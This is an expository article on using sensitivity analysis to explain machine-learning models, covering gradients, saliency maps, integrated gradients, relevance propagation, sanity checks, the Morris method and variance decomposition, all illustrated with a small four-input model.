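# Sensitivity Analysis as a Basis for Explaining Model Predictions, for Whole Models and for Single Cases

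## Explaining a model by changing its inputs

For most explanatory purposes, a trained prediction model is a function. It takes a list of values that describe a case, called features, and returns an output such as a price or the probability of a disease. Training fits the function to past cases with known outcomes. After that the function stays fixed, and anyone with access can run it on any input. But a neural network or a large ensemble of decision trees has too many terms for a person to see, by reading it, why one patient received a high score.

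Sensitivity analysis is the study of how changes in a function's inputs change its output. The analyst doesn't need to see inside the function, only to run it, change one or more inputs, run it again and compare the outputs. *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* (Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues) traces the practice to the statistical design of experiments in the early twentieth century. It became a field of its own in the 1970s and 1980s, when computers let scientists run a simulation many times. Hydrologists, nuclear safety engineers and economists use it, and the European Union requires it for policy assessment (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023, *Position Paper*). Machine learning researchers developed their own explanation methods largely apart from this work, though some recognized the connection early. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*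 (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2014), for example, calls its method "sensitivity analysis-based".

### Sensitivity and uncertainty

The related method of uncertainty analysis measures how uncertain an output is, while sensitivity analysis allocates that uncertainty to its sources among the inputs. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) adopts this division. Suppose a school's heating bill depends on the gas price and the winter temperature, both unknown in advance. In an uncertainty analysis, an analyst runs the budget model over many plausible winters and prices and finds that the bill will probably fall between £40,000 and £70,000. A sensitivity analysis could then show that most of this spread comes from the gas price.

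Explaining a single prediction calls for the broader sense of sensitivity analysis given above, which, unlike many definitions, does not require uncertainty. When a bank's model scores a loan application, for example, the applicant's income is known, but the analyst changes it to learn how the model responds. If the analyst draws the replacement incomes from a probability distribution, that distribution describes the population of applicants, not uncertainty about this applicant's income.

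### A four-input example

A small model makes the definitions concrete:

f = 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4

X1 and X4 are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. X2 and X3 each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability. All four inputs are independent. The average prediction over this population is 0. The term 3·X1·X2 is an interaction because the sign of X2 determines whether an increase in X1 raises or lowers the output, and no sum of separate effects for X1 and X2 can reproduce that.

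The single case to explain is x = (0.1, 1, 1, 0.2). The interaction term contributes 0.3, X3 contributes 1 and the last term contributes 0.4, which gives a prediction of 1.7.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) built this model in *GRANITE* to show why explanation methods disagree. In their version, X4 follows a normal distribution centred on the value of X3. Only methods that account for this dependence credit X4 with part of X3's effect. Making the inputs independent removes this source of disagreement but keeps the interaction.

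### Local and global, instance and model

Local sensitivity is how the output responds to changes made at or near one input, and it is usually measured by the derivative. Global sensitivity is how the output responds when all inputs vary over a stated probability distribution, and its best-known measures are shares of the output's variance. Scholbeck and colleagues formally distinguish the two by treating the inputs as fixed numbers in a local analysis and as random variables in a global one.

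Specialists in the field have pressed for global methods because varying one input at a time from a single starting point can miss interactions entirely. In the four-input model, an analyst who starts from the natural centre of the population, with X1 and X4 at 0, and switches X2 from +1 to −1 will see no change, because X2 acts only by multiplying X1. The analyst could easily conclude that X2 has no effect, although it does have one at almost every other starting point. Tarantola and colleagues find that local approaches still dominate in practically all disciplines.

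An instance-level explanation explains why a model gave its output for one input, while a model-level explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole population of inputs. Robnik-Šikonja (2018) makes this distinction in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* and adds that a model-level explanation is usually an aggregate of many instance-level explanations.

Machine learning researchers also use the words "local" and "global" for this second distinction. For example, *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) calls the explanation of one patient's diagnosis "local interpretability", and *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) presents global sensitivity analysis as a representative technique for global explanation. Often local sensitivity does explain single cases and global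 sensitivity whole models, as the shared vocabulary suggests, but all four combinations exist.

| | Explains one case | Explains the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes near an input | The derivative at that input | Derivatives averaged over many inputs |
| Changes over the whole distribution | SHAP values for one prediction | Shares of the output's variance |

SHAP values divide one prediction's difference from the average prediction among the features. They explain a single case, but the usual way of computing them replaces features with values from the entire population. Averaged derivatives, by contrast, summarize the whole model using only tiny local changes. Tarantola and colleagues describe these derivatives as a bridge between the local and global schools.

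Both distinctions change the answer. We start with the range of variation, still using the single case x. Changing X1 by 0.01 moves the prediction by 0.03, while the same change to X4 moves it by 0.02, so X1 looks more influential. But replacing X1 with its population average of 0 lowers the prediction by 0.3, and replacing X4 with its average, also 0, lowers it by 0.4. The order reverses because X1, despite its steeper slope, is close to its average in this case.

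Two inputs can also rank differently for a single case than for the population. At x, switching X3 from +1 to −1 lowers the prediction by 2, while switching X2 lowers it by only 0.6. Across the population, switching X3 always changes the output by 2, while switching X2 changes it by six times the absolute value of X1, which averages about 4.8. X2 is therefore more influential than X3 for the model as a whole but less influential for x. X3 has the larger effect in about 26% of cases, those in which X1 lies between −1/3 and 1/3.

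### Three independent choices

Explaining a model by changing its inputs requires choosing where the inputs vary, whether to average the results over many cases, and which quantity to explain. That quantity need not be the prediction. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) distinguish the output for one input, the variance of the output across the population, and the model's expected error.

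Explaining the error, unlike explaining the other two quantities, requires the true outcome. Suppose the outcome for x was 1.1. With X2 at its actual value of +1, the model predicted 1.7 and was wrong by 0.6. With X2 at −1, it would have predicted exactly 1.1. So X2 influenced the prediction but made it less accurate. Similarly, across a population, if a model has fitted a chance pattern in its training data, a feature with no bearing on the outcome can account for much of the output's variance without improving accuracy.

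Covert and colleagues argue for this kind of independence across 26 existing methods, which they analyse as combinations of three decisions: how to remove a feature's information, which behaviour of the model to examine, and how to summarise the effects of removing many groups of features. Any option for one decision can be combined with any option for the others, and they built more than 60 new methods this way. Several of the existing methods apply the same calculation, the Shapley value, to different quantities. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory that averages a feature's added contribution over all orders in which features can be revealed. SHAP applies it to one prediction, LossSHAP to the error of one prediction, SAGE to the error over a dataset, and Shapley effects to the variance of the output.

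Variance-based analysis can also explain a model's behaviour near a single case x. A single output has no variance, but an analyst can vary the inputs within a narrow band around x, instead of across the whole population, and divide the resulting variance among the inputs.

With so many combinations available, calling a feature "important" without further explanation is close to meaningless. Scholbeck and colleagues argue that machine learning has no definition of true feature importance, so the word's meaning often depends on the method, and that scores from different methods often cannot be compared. In sensitivity analysis, the older field, practitioners first state the purpose of the analysis. For example, an engineer who wants to know which inputs can safely be held constant picks a different index from one who wants to know which input to measure more precisely.

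### The model and the world

All of these quantities describe the function, not how the outcome would respond if a feature changed in reality. For example, a model might use body temperature to help predict whether a patient has an infection. Lowering the recorded temperature lowers the predicted probability. A drug that reduces the fever will also lower the prediction, but the infection will remain because the fever was its effect. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) explains that standard training exploits associations of any kind. A model may rely on causes of the outcome, on its effects, or on variables that only help to reconstruct some unobserved influence.

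*CAS* (2026), a proposal for a causal attribution score, sets the two targets side by side. SHAP and similar methods explain f(x) − f_base, the gap between one prediction and a reference prediction. Somebody deciding whether to intervene needs

E[Y(a1) − Y(a0) | X = x]

where Y(a) is the outcome that would follow from taking action a. The expression is the average difference in outcome between two actions, among people with features x. The model f does not appear in it.

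A real cause can also receive a low score. *FADO* (2026), which trains a neural network to estimate causal effects from tables of data, describes a feature that has little importance for the predictor, although manipulating it would greatly change the outcome. This can happen when a cause acts through a second feature that the model also receives, since the second may then supply all the information the model needs. In an example from *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024), a television presenter reads out a weather model's forecast. Their two columns of data are identical, so a program that predicts rain can use either with equal accuracy. If it uses the presenter's, its sensitivity to the weather model is zero, even though only the weather model produces forecasts.

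*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that score features for single predictions, lists misreadings found in published applied papers. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's score. This is wrong even as a claim about the model, because at x the SHAP value of X4 is 0.4, but raising X4 by one unit raises the prediction by 2. Another is that a higher score means a feature is more important "for the underlying phenomenon", when the score describes only the model.

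The taxonomy also rules out saying that a feature "caused" a prediction, which seems too strict. Rerunning a fixed function with one input changed is a controlled experiment on that function. Robnik-Šikonja describes such methods as attempts to capture the causal relationship between a given model's inputs and outputs, and considers the true causal relationships in the world to be typically hidden, except in artificial problems. A rejected loan applicant may have good reason to care about what caused the model's prediction, since the model made the decision. But it doesn't follow that a feature that lowers the score also makes people default.

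The caution matters more for machine learning than for the simulations where sensitivity analysis developed, because a trained model links inputs to outputs through correlations. In a simulation, as Razavi and colleagues point out, those links are usually hypothesised causes. A hydrologist who finds that a river model is sensitive to soil depth has learned what the theory behind the model implies, and the finding is as reliable as that theory.

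Under some conditions, a model's sensitivity to a feature does match the feature's causal effect. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* gives the example of the partial dependence curve, which shows the average prediction as one feature varies. The curve matches the feature's average causal effect if the model predicts well and the other features form a valid adjustment set. Roughly, this means that the other features account for whatever influences both the feature and the outcome, and include none of the feature's own consequences. Establishing that the adjustment set is valid requires knowledge from outside the model. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) works out conditions of this sort and warns that unobserved variables can invalidate the causal interpretation.

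Robnik-Šikonja reports that more accurate models tend to allow better explanations. But accuracy does not guarantee that an explanation matches the true process behind the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared explanations with that process and found that agreement varied substantially across pairings of dataset and model, even where the average looked strong. Equally accurate models can represent the same task in quite different ways, and an explanation reflects whichever model the analyst trained.

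An experiment in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) shows that being faithful to the model can make an explanation worse at identifying the inputs that determine the outcome. The researchers took real gene-expression data and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and ranked the genes by two kinds of Shapley value. One kind breaks the correlations between genes. It reflects what the regression computes, so it gives no credit to the genes the regression dropped. The other preserves the correlations and recovered more of the 40 genes, because it gives some credit to dropped genes as well.

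## Sensitivity at a single input

The most direct way to measure a model's sensitivity at one input is to compute the gradient of its output there. The gradient contains one partial derivative per feature, which is the rate at which the output changes as that feature increases slightly while the others stay fixed. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed using the gradient to explain single decisions by any classifier.

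### The gradient as an explanation

Take a classifier that sorts cases into a positive and a negative class, and let p(x) be its probability that case x is positive. Baehrens and colleagues define the explanation of a case x₀ as the gradient of p at that case:

η(x₀) = ∇p(x) at x = x₀

The sign of an entry shows whether a small increase in the feature would raise the probability (positive) or lower it (negative), and the absolute value shows how strong the effect is. Together, the entries form a vector that points in the direction in which the probability rises fastest. The sizes of entries can be compared only between features on a common scale, since a derivative per metre is a hundred times the derivative per centimetre.

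Many classifiers return a label and no probability. Nudging a feature then changes nothing until the label suddenly flips, so the derivative is useless. Baehrens and colleagues get around this by building a second classifier that imitates the first. They give each training point the label that the original classifier assigns to it, whether or not that label is correct. The stand-in's probability for class c at a point x is then the share of nearby points with that label, weighted by closeness:

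p̂(c | x) = (sum of k(x − xᵢ) over points labelled c) / (sum of k(x − xᵢ) over all points)

Here k is a bell-shaped function whose value decreases with distance. Its width is the only setting, and the researchers choose the width at which the two classifiers disagree least often. The stand-in is smooth, so it has a gradient everywhere. For this version they differentiate the probability of *leaving* the assigned class. This reverses the signs, so a positive entry means that increasing the feature makes the assigned label less likely.

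They tried the stand-in on the Iris data, which describes 150 flowers from three species by the length and width of their petals and sepals. The task was to distinguish *Iris versicolor* from the other two species. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a flower according to the four most similar training flowers, learned from 100 flowers and misclassified 4 of the remaining 50. Petal size mattered most, but its effect ran in opposite directions for the other two species. The model classifies *setosa* flowers as not *versicolor* because their petals are too small, and *virginica* flowers as not *versicolor* because their petals are too large.

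Baehrens and colleagues contrast such explanations with model-level scores, which they call an "ensemble view". In their artificial example, one class fills a triangle in a plane. The two coordinates are equally important overall, but along two of the triangle's edges the prediction depends almost entirely on one coordinate.

Their largest study concerned chemicals that cause mutations in DNA, which drug developers need to avoid. It used 6,512 compounds with results from the Ames test, the standard laboratory test for mutagenicity, and described each compound by its counts of 142 molecular substructures. The researchers trained a Gaussian process classifier, which produces probabilities and so needs no stand-in, on 2,000 compounds and computed gradients for the other 4,512. Chemists already knew ten of the substructures as toxicophores, which tend to make a molecule mutagenic, and five as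 detoxifying, but the model was trained only on the counts and the test results.

Nine of the ten toxicophores had positive gradients, and all five detoxifying substructures had negative ones. In a ranking of all 142 features by mean gradient, the nine averaged 19th place and the five averaged 138th. The tenth toxicophore came 81st, and very few compounds in the data contained it. This comparison tests the model and the explanation together, since even accurate gradients would have failed it if the model had been badly trained.

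The ranking could not show that steroids were an exception. The gradient for epoxide, a known toxicophore, was slightly negative for almost all steroids containing it and positive for almost all other compounds containing it. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to epoxide's toxic effect. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025) warn in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks* that averages of gradients can hide such regions of the input space.

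### Saliency maps

In an image classifier the features are pixels, so the gradient has one entry per pixel and can be displayed as an image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) called this image a saliency map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start with a linear model, which scores a class by a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of each weight gives that pixel's importance. Near any one image, a linear function whose weights are the gradient approximates a deep network, even though the network as a whole is far from linear. The map shows the absolute value of each entry or, for colour images, the largest absolute value among the colour channels at each pixel. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues credit Baehrens and colleagues with a similar earlier technique.

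The pixels with the largest gradients often lie on the object. To test this, Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to start an algorithm that outlines objects, and entered the result in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their network, trained only on image labels, had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on object positions. The gradient therefore carries information about where an object is. But finding the object is a different task from explaining the classification, because a network may also use the background. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a cabbage butterfly, for which their method also highlighted the leaf.

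### What would change the output, and what makes up its value

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, separate two questions about an image that a network has classified as a car: what would make it more or less a car, and what makes it a car. Gradients address the first. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) goes further and denies that earlier gradient methods explain the decision at all. That seems too narrow a use of "explain", since someone who wants a different decision needs to know what would change it.

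The difference is already visible in a linear classifier. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) points out that the classifier's output is a sum of terms x·w, each a feature's value times its weight, while sensitivity analysis returns w² or |w|, which in this case does not depend on the feature's value.

In the four-input model, f = 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4, the case to explain is x = (0.1, 1, 1, 0.2) and the prediction is 1.7. X2 is always +1 or −1, so differentiating with respect to it means treating it as a number that can vary continuously. The derivatives at x are:

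- for X1, 3·X2 = 3
- for X2, 3·X1 = 0.3
- for X3, 1
- for X4, 2

These numbers do not determine the prediction. Adding 100 to the model's output would raise the prediction to 101.7 and leave every derivative unchanged. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) argue more generally in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* that a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its derivative there. They also want to explain a classification relative to the decision boundary, but the gradient may not point towards the nearest part of it.

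One remedy is to multiply each derivative by the feature's value. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as an approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. At x the products are 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, 1 × 1 = 1 and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. They sum to 2.0, which is 0.3 too much.

The excess comes from the interaction. Setting X1 to zero removes the whole term 3·X1·X2, worth 0.3, and so does setting X2 to zero. Each score is correct for its own feature, but adding them counts the term twice. Montavon and colleagues note that the products do add up to the output for piecewise linear functions in which scaling all inputs by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor. Some neural networks without constant terms meet this condition. The four-input model does not meet it because doubling every input quadruples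 the interaction term.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, avoids the double counting. The analyst chooses a baseline b, an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. The method then follows the straight line from b to x and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

With a baseline of zero for all four features, the point a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input is (0.1α, α, α, 0.2α). The derivative for X1 there is 3α, which averages 1.5 over the path, so X1 scores 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. The derivative for X2 is 0.3α, which averages 0.15, so X2 scores 0.15 × 1 = 0.15. The other two derivatives are constant, so X3 and X4 keep their scores of 1 and 0.4.

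| | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at x | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | |
| Gradient | 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | |
| Gradient times input | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

The scores now sum to f(x) − f(b) = 1.7 − 0. This property, called completeness, holds for any baseline and follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning, because each score is a share of an actual difference in output.

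Completeness fixes only the total, and the baseline affects how the method divides it. No case in the population has the baseline value X2 = 0. If the baseline for X2 is +1 instead, with the others still at 0, X1 receives the whole 0.3 and X2 receives nothing. If it is −1, X2 receives the 0.3 and X1 nothing. The model's output is 0 at all three baselines, so they all fit Sundararajan and colleagues' advice to pick a baseline with a score near zero. The size of the interaction also depends on the baseline. The formula that Fumagalli and colleagues give for interactions relative to a baseline yields 3·(x1 − b1)·(x2 − b2), which is 0.3, 0 and 0.6 for X2 baselines of 0, +1 and −1.

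The scores also depend on the path. If X1 moves from 0 to 0.1 first, while X2 is still 0, the output stays the same, and X2 gets all the credit when it moves afterwards. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives two features equal scores when the function treats them interchangeably and they have equal values and equal baselines.

Another limitation of both methods is that a feature whose value is zero, or equal to its baseline, always scores zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as 0, multiplying by the input removes the ball from the explanation.

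Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced, also divides up the output's value but needs no derivative. It passes the prediction back from the network's output one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it in proportion to what they contributed. A neuron with a share of 2 that received inputs of 3 and 1 passes back 1.5 and 0.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' scores sum to the prediction. Bach and colleagues stress that conserving the total does not guarantee a sensible result. They construct a scheme that conserves it but gives every feature the same sign as the prediction, so no feature can count against the prediction.

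Sundararajan and colleagues object that this method can give different scores to two networks that produce the same output for every input, whereas gradients and integrated gradients depend only on the function a network computes. How much this matters depends on whether one wants to explain the function or the particular network that computes it. Shrikumar and colleagues show that the basic propagation rule reduces to gradient times input if all activations are piecewise linear and the rule includes the constant terms.

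### Flat regions, missing data and noise

A derivative of zero may mean that a feature is irrelevant, or only that its effect has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function that rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only input and accounts for the whole output. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the correct score of 1, because the function rises over the first half of the path from 0 to 2.

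The problem also occurs in trained networks. Shrikumar and colleagues trained one to recognise DNA sequences that contain two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. Sequences with only one of them belonged to the negative class. In a positive example they show, gradient times input missed GATA, even though the classification depends on it. Their own method, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, found both patterns.

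Baehrens and colleagues found the same weakness in their method. The probability of a cluster's class can peak at the centre of the cluster, where the gradient is then zero. Second derivatives can still identify the feature that matters most, but not a direction, because moving either way lowers the probability. If the probability is flat, second derivatives fail too. A stand-in classifier with a wider kernel restores non-zero gradients, but the explanation then depends partly on the width the analyst chose. For a step-like classifier, the best-matching width gives zero vectors away from the boundary, a somewhat larger width gives useful directions, and a width that is too large gives wrong ones.

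Far from the training data, the gradient describes behaviour that the model did not learn from data. For example, the probability predicted by a Gaussian process classifier returns to 0.5 in regions without data. Beyond the outermost negative cases, the probability of the positive class therefore rises toward 0.5 with distance from the data, and the gradient points away from every known case, including the positive ones. Baehrens and colleagues note that these gradient vectors are very short. An analyst can tell from their length that the effects are weak, but rescaling the vectors to unit length removes this information.

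Gradients can be noisy even at ordinary inputs. Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed an image into a second one that a person cannot tell from the first. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the partial derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages the resulting gradients. Noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked best, and using more than about 50 copies changed the result little. Baehrens and colleagues had earlier suggested a similar local average to limit the effect of outliers in the training data.

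With averaging, the explanation describes the average slope around a point instead of the slope at that point. In the four-input model the two are the same, because each derivative is constant or proportional to one input, so symmetric noise cancels out. In a deep network they can differ greatly. Smilkov and colleagues judged the improvement by eye because nobody knows what the correct map would be, and they acknowledge that scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision.

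### Randomisation tests

Judging maps by eye proved unreliable. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that an explanation of a trained model should change if the model loses what it has learned. In their first test, they replaced the network's weights with random values, either layer by layer from the output down until all were replaced, or in a single layer while the rest stayed trained. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though it did no better than chance on new images. In both tests, they used several similarity measures to compare the resulting maps with those of the properly trained network. The networks ranged from small ones for handwritten digits to Inception v3, a large network for photographs.

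Plain gradients changed substantially, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at an internal layer to produce a coarse map. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers were random. Smilkov and colleagues had found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps of the methods they compared. Adebayo and colleagues point out that its maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no trained model.

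Integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized, although their signed scores stopped correlating with the originals almost as soon as randomization began. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the input, and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image. Some resemblance to the input is legitimate, because a feature's contribution depends on its value as well as on the model. But the resemblance means that a viewer can't tell from the picture whether the network has learned anything.

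The result for guided backpropagation may depend on the images used in the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test on tasks designed so that each image contains several objects but only one determines the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed. Their maps highlighted the relevant object and looked clearly different from those of a random network.

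Researchers still use the test in 2025 and 2026. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists variants that randomise layers from the top down or the bottom up, and one that averages over noisy copies of the input to stabilise the result. Recent methods vary in how well they do. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a poor result for SplitLRP, a form of relevance propagation, whose maps barely changed after the last three feed-forward layers of the image network VGG16 were randomised (rank correlation about 1.00). *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a good result from randomising every weight and testing on 100 images. The regions selected by the new and original masks overlapped by only about 4% of their combined area. These two figures are not comparable, because the first study left most of the network intact and the second randomised all of it.

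*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) used another version, with ten randomly chosen layers, and added a test that shuffles the image's pixels. Its main finding is that explanations of larger vision models do not consistently locate the object better than explanations of smaller ones.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task at hand. In an extreme case, a program could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and print the output as scores. Any change to the weights would completely change its maps, so it would pass both tests even though its scores explain nothing.

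## Sensitivity over the whole range of inputs

The slope of the four-input model with respect to X1 is 3 at x = (0.1, 1, 1, 0.2), but −3 in the half of the population where X2 is −1. The global methods that need the least computation deal with this by measuring local effects at many inputs and averaging them. Methods that need more computation divide the output's variance among the features.

### The Morris method

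Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, proposed a design for simulations with a moderate to large number of inputs. Analysts mostly use it for screening, which means separating the few features that matter from the many that don't. It works as follows:

1. Divide each feature's range into a few levels, often four, so that the possible inputs form a grid.
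2. Pick a random point on the grid and run the model.
3. Change one feature by a fixed step and run the model again. The change in output divided by the step is that feature's *elementary effect* at that point.
4. From the new point, change another feature, and continue in random order until every feature has moved once.
5. Repeat the whole path from other random starting points, typically 10 to 50 times.
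6. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each feature's effects.

Here is one path through the four-input model, f = 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4, with steps in each feature's own units:

| Run | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | Output | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −3.5 | X1: −3 / 1 = −3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −5.5 | X3: −2 / −2 = 1 |
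| 4 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3.5 | X2: 9 / 2 = 4.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 5.5 | X4: 2 / 1 = 2 |

Five runs give four effects because each run except the first and last is part of two comparisons. In general, r paths through k features require r(k + 1) runs.

X1 has an effect of −3 here because X2 was −1 when X1 changed. Had X2 been +1, the effect would have been +3. Over many paths the two values are equally common, so the effects of X1 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The effect of X4 is always 2, so its standard deviation is 0. A large standard deviation is a sign that a feature interacts with others or acts non-linearly, but it does not distinguish between the two.

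A ranking by the signed mean would put X1 level with a feature the model ignores, since X1's positive and negative effects cancel. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, identify this cancellation as the measure's main weakness because the analyst misses an influential feature. Looking at the mean and the spread together would reveal the problem but is impractical for a model with many inputs and several outputs, so they average the absolute values of the effects instead. This gives 3 for X1, about 2.4 for X2, 2 for X4 and 1 for X3.

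The absolute mean loses the direction of the effect. The signed mean can be computed from the same runs, and comparing the two shows whether the direction is consistent. For X4 both equal 2, so raising X4 always raises the output. For X1 the signed mean is 0 and the absolute mean is 3, so the direction depends on the other features.

Campolongo and colleagues tested the change on a function of 12 features whose output falls over the first half of each feature's range and rises over the second. Most of the signed means were zero, but the absolute means tracked the features' exact shares of the variance well with only 130 runs.

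They then applied the method to a model of how dimethylsulphide, a sulphur gas that ocean plankton release, reacts in the atmosphere. The model had 56 uncertain inputs and five outputs, and each run took one to five minutes. Ten paths required 570 runs. Rain intensity ranked first or second for every output, which suggested that the model's crude treatment of rain needed more work. In a separate variance-based check, the 14 least influential inputs together accounted for less than 1% of the variance of each output.

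### Averaged derivatives

The Morris method takes large steps, so it can miss behaviour on a finer scale. Derivative-based global measures replace the steps with exact slopes at random inputs. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, survey several and regard the mean squared derivative as the most useful in practice:

νᵢ = E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²]

Squaring the slopes stops positive and negative ones from cancelling. In the four-input model, ν is 9 for X1 and 4 for X4. If a program can differentiate the model in reverse, as in the backward pass that produces saliency maps, finding all the derivatives at one input takes at most four to six times as much computation as running the model once, however many features there are.

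The main use of ν is to put an upper limit on the total index, a feature's share of the output variance including all its interactions. To define that share, fix every feature except Xᵢ, let Xᵢ vary over its distribution, and take the variance of the output. Then average this variance over the population and divide by the overall variance:

Tᵢ = E[Var(f | all features except Xᵢ)] / Var(f)

The limit follows from the Poincaré inequality. For a function g of one random variable, the inequality is Var(g) ≤ C·E[(g′)²], where the constant C depends only on the variable's distribution. For a normal distribution C is the variance, and for a uniform distribution on an interval of length L it is L²/π². With all the other features fixed, f is a function of Xᵢ alone, so the inequality applies. Averaging both sides over the other features and dividing by Var(f) gives

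Tᵢ ≤ C·νᵢ / Var(f)

The variance of the four-input model is 14, as shown below, and C is 1 for both normal features, so the limits are 9/14 for X1 and 4/14 for X4. Both limits are exact because the output is linear in each of these features.

The analyst can set a feature aside without computing its index if the limit falls below a threshold, such as the 5% that *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2016) uses as an illustration. A high limit is much less informative. In Kucherenko and Iooss's test function of eight features, the limit for the most influential feature is 3.83, although its true share is 0.79 and no share can exceed 1. For the four least influential features, the limit is about 0.0005 and the true share about 0.0001, which is accurate enough to rule them out.

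Rankings by ν can also mislead. Suppose the four-input model had an extra term, 0.1·sin(100·X5), with X5 normally distributed. This small, rapid oscillation is steep almost everywhere, so ν for X5 is about 50, far above the 9 for X1. But the term contributes only 0.005 to the output's variance of about 14.

The measure also depends on the scale of the features. Roustant and colleagues consider the sum of two standard normal features, where the limit for each feature equals its true share, 1/2. Re-expressing each feature as its percentile leaves the shares unchanged but makes the limit infinite, because in the tails a tiny change in percentile corresponds to a huge change in value.

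For many machine learning models, the limit isn't available. X2 takes only the values −1 and +1, and a function can be flat around each value but still differ between them. Roustant and colleagues show that no constant C exists for a distribution with such a gap. Decision trees cause a similar problem even with continuous features. Their output is constant except where it jumps, so the derivative is zero at almost every input, however much influence the feature has. The Morris method still works in both cases because its steps are large enough to cross the gap or the jump.

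### Splitting the function and its variance

An analyst who wants actual shares, and not only limits on them, can use a decomposition that Hoeffding published in 1948 and Sobol' later made the basis of his sensitivity indices. Machine learning researchers know it as functional ANOVA. It writes the model as a constant, plus one function for each feature, plus one for each pair, and so on up to a function of all the features:

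f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Averaging gives the terms one after another. The constant is the mean output. The main effect of a feature is the mean output among cases with a given value of that feature, minus the constant. A pair's interaction is whatever the pair adds beyond that:

f₀ = E[f]

fᵢ(xᵢ) = E[f | Xᵢ = xᵢ] − f₀

fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[f | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Xⱼ = xⱼ] − fᵢ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xⱼ) − f₀

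Terms for larger groups follow the same pattern, and the last one takes up the remainder, so the sum is always exactly f.

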